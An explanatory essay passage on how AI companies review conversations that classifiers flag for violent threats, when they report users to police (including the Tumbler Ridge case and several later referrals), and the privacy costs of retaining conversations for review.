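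Companies have more discretion in responding to threats of violence, and can fail by doing too little. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, human reviewers examined it, and the company banned it without telling the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the account belonged to the suspect in the February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died and about 25 were injured.

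O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by the law firm Edelson, roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police. The classifier had flagged the activity, and the important decision, whether to call the police, came afterwards. The ban was also less effective than it seemed, because the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

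OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, which no longer require a user to mention a target, a method and a time. O’Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, investigate the most serious cases further, and notify the police of an "imminent and credible risk".

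The rule at the start of this section can justify reports that are usually wrong, if the stakes are high enough. US regulators value a life saved at roughly $13 million, so preventing an attack that would kill eight people would be worth about $104 million. If a police visit had a 10% chance of preventing such an attack, each correct report would be worth about $10 million. A wrong report might cost $30,000 on average, if one in ten wrong reports led to an arrest as damaging as the one for which Detroit paid $300,000. Reports would then break even when about one in 350 concerned a future mass killer.

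It is hard to find out whether the criteria are that precise. The killer's account stands out after an attack, but the reviewers in 2025 may have seen hundreds of similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. According to Edelson's page, OpenAI explained its caution to a Canadian newspaper by saying that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin. If ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users, that is about one referral for every 6 million users. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027. A count of referrals would be of little use for estimating precision without the number that uncovered a real danger.

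Recent cases show how hard it can be to decide whether a report was right:

- OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had described plans to kill his former girlfriend. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that the woman had saved many harassing messages, and that he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.
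- Anthropic reported a Claude user in San Francisco who said he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. He later said he had been joking, and police had not arrested or charged him by early September, as Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, recounts.
- Anthropic also reported a Florida woman who told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office and later that she had a new gun. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*.

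The first case meets something like Detroit's standard, because the former girlfriend's evidence did not come from the chats. In the other two, the threats themselves were the main publicly known evidence. Waiting for independent evidence would be dangerous when someone threatens to attack within hours, so the police have to look for it immediately after the report.

Brinsa doesn't object to either of Anthropic's reports but notes that the company has not published who decides or what threshold they use. Pressure to report more is growing. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) says that a coalition of US prosecutors urged AI companies in December to expand their safeguards. Companies also have an incentive to report too much, because failing to report a user who goes on to kill someone brings headlines and lawsuits, while a mistaken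 police visit usually stays private.

### Keeping conversations for review

Human review, appeals and reports all require the company to keep conversations, nearly all of which are harmless. In the billion-request example, a company that keeps everything stores about 20 million harmless requests for every harmful one its classifier missed. Employees could read the stored conversations, hackers could steal them, and courts could demand them. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests.

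Monitoring may also change what people write. Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary may stop confiding in it after hearing of an arrest. That protects nobody if the person was harmless, and it removes a warning sign if the person was dangerous.

Companies reply that they need the data to catch attacks spread over many requests, and that they limit how they use it. For example, according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic will not train new models on the business data it keeps for 30 days. This addresses the worry about training, but the data can still be stolen or legally demanded for as long as it exists.

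Keeping only flagged conversations would protect the privacy of far more people. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the company would store 500,000 requests out of every billion. Reviewers could still handle appeals, but they could not go back to look for misuse the classifier missed, or see the harmless-looking steps that led up to a flag.

Deleting everything immediately creates a different problem, because the company then has to make more decisions as requests arrive. OpenAI adds request-level blocks for API customers whose data it does not retain. Those customers gain privacy but probably see more interruptions, and a wrongly blocked user has no stored conversation to support an appeal.

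Privacy can also conflict with accuracy when a company calls the police. In the San Francisco case, according to Common Dreams, Anthropic told officers that the user intended to kill its staff but did not give them the chats. In the Florida case, investigators received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Withholding text exposes less of a user's private life, but it makes the police rely on the company's judgement, much as Detroit's detectives relied on software. Handing over the flagged exchange and a few messages around it would let officers judge the threat for themselves without seeing the rest of the account.
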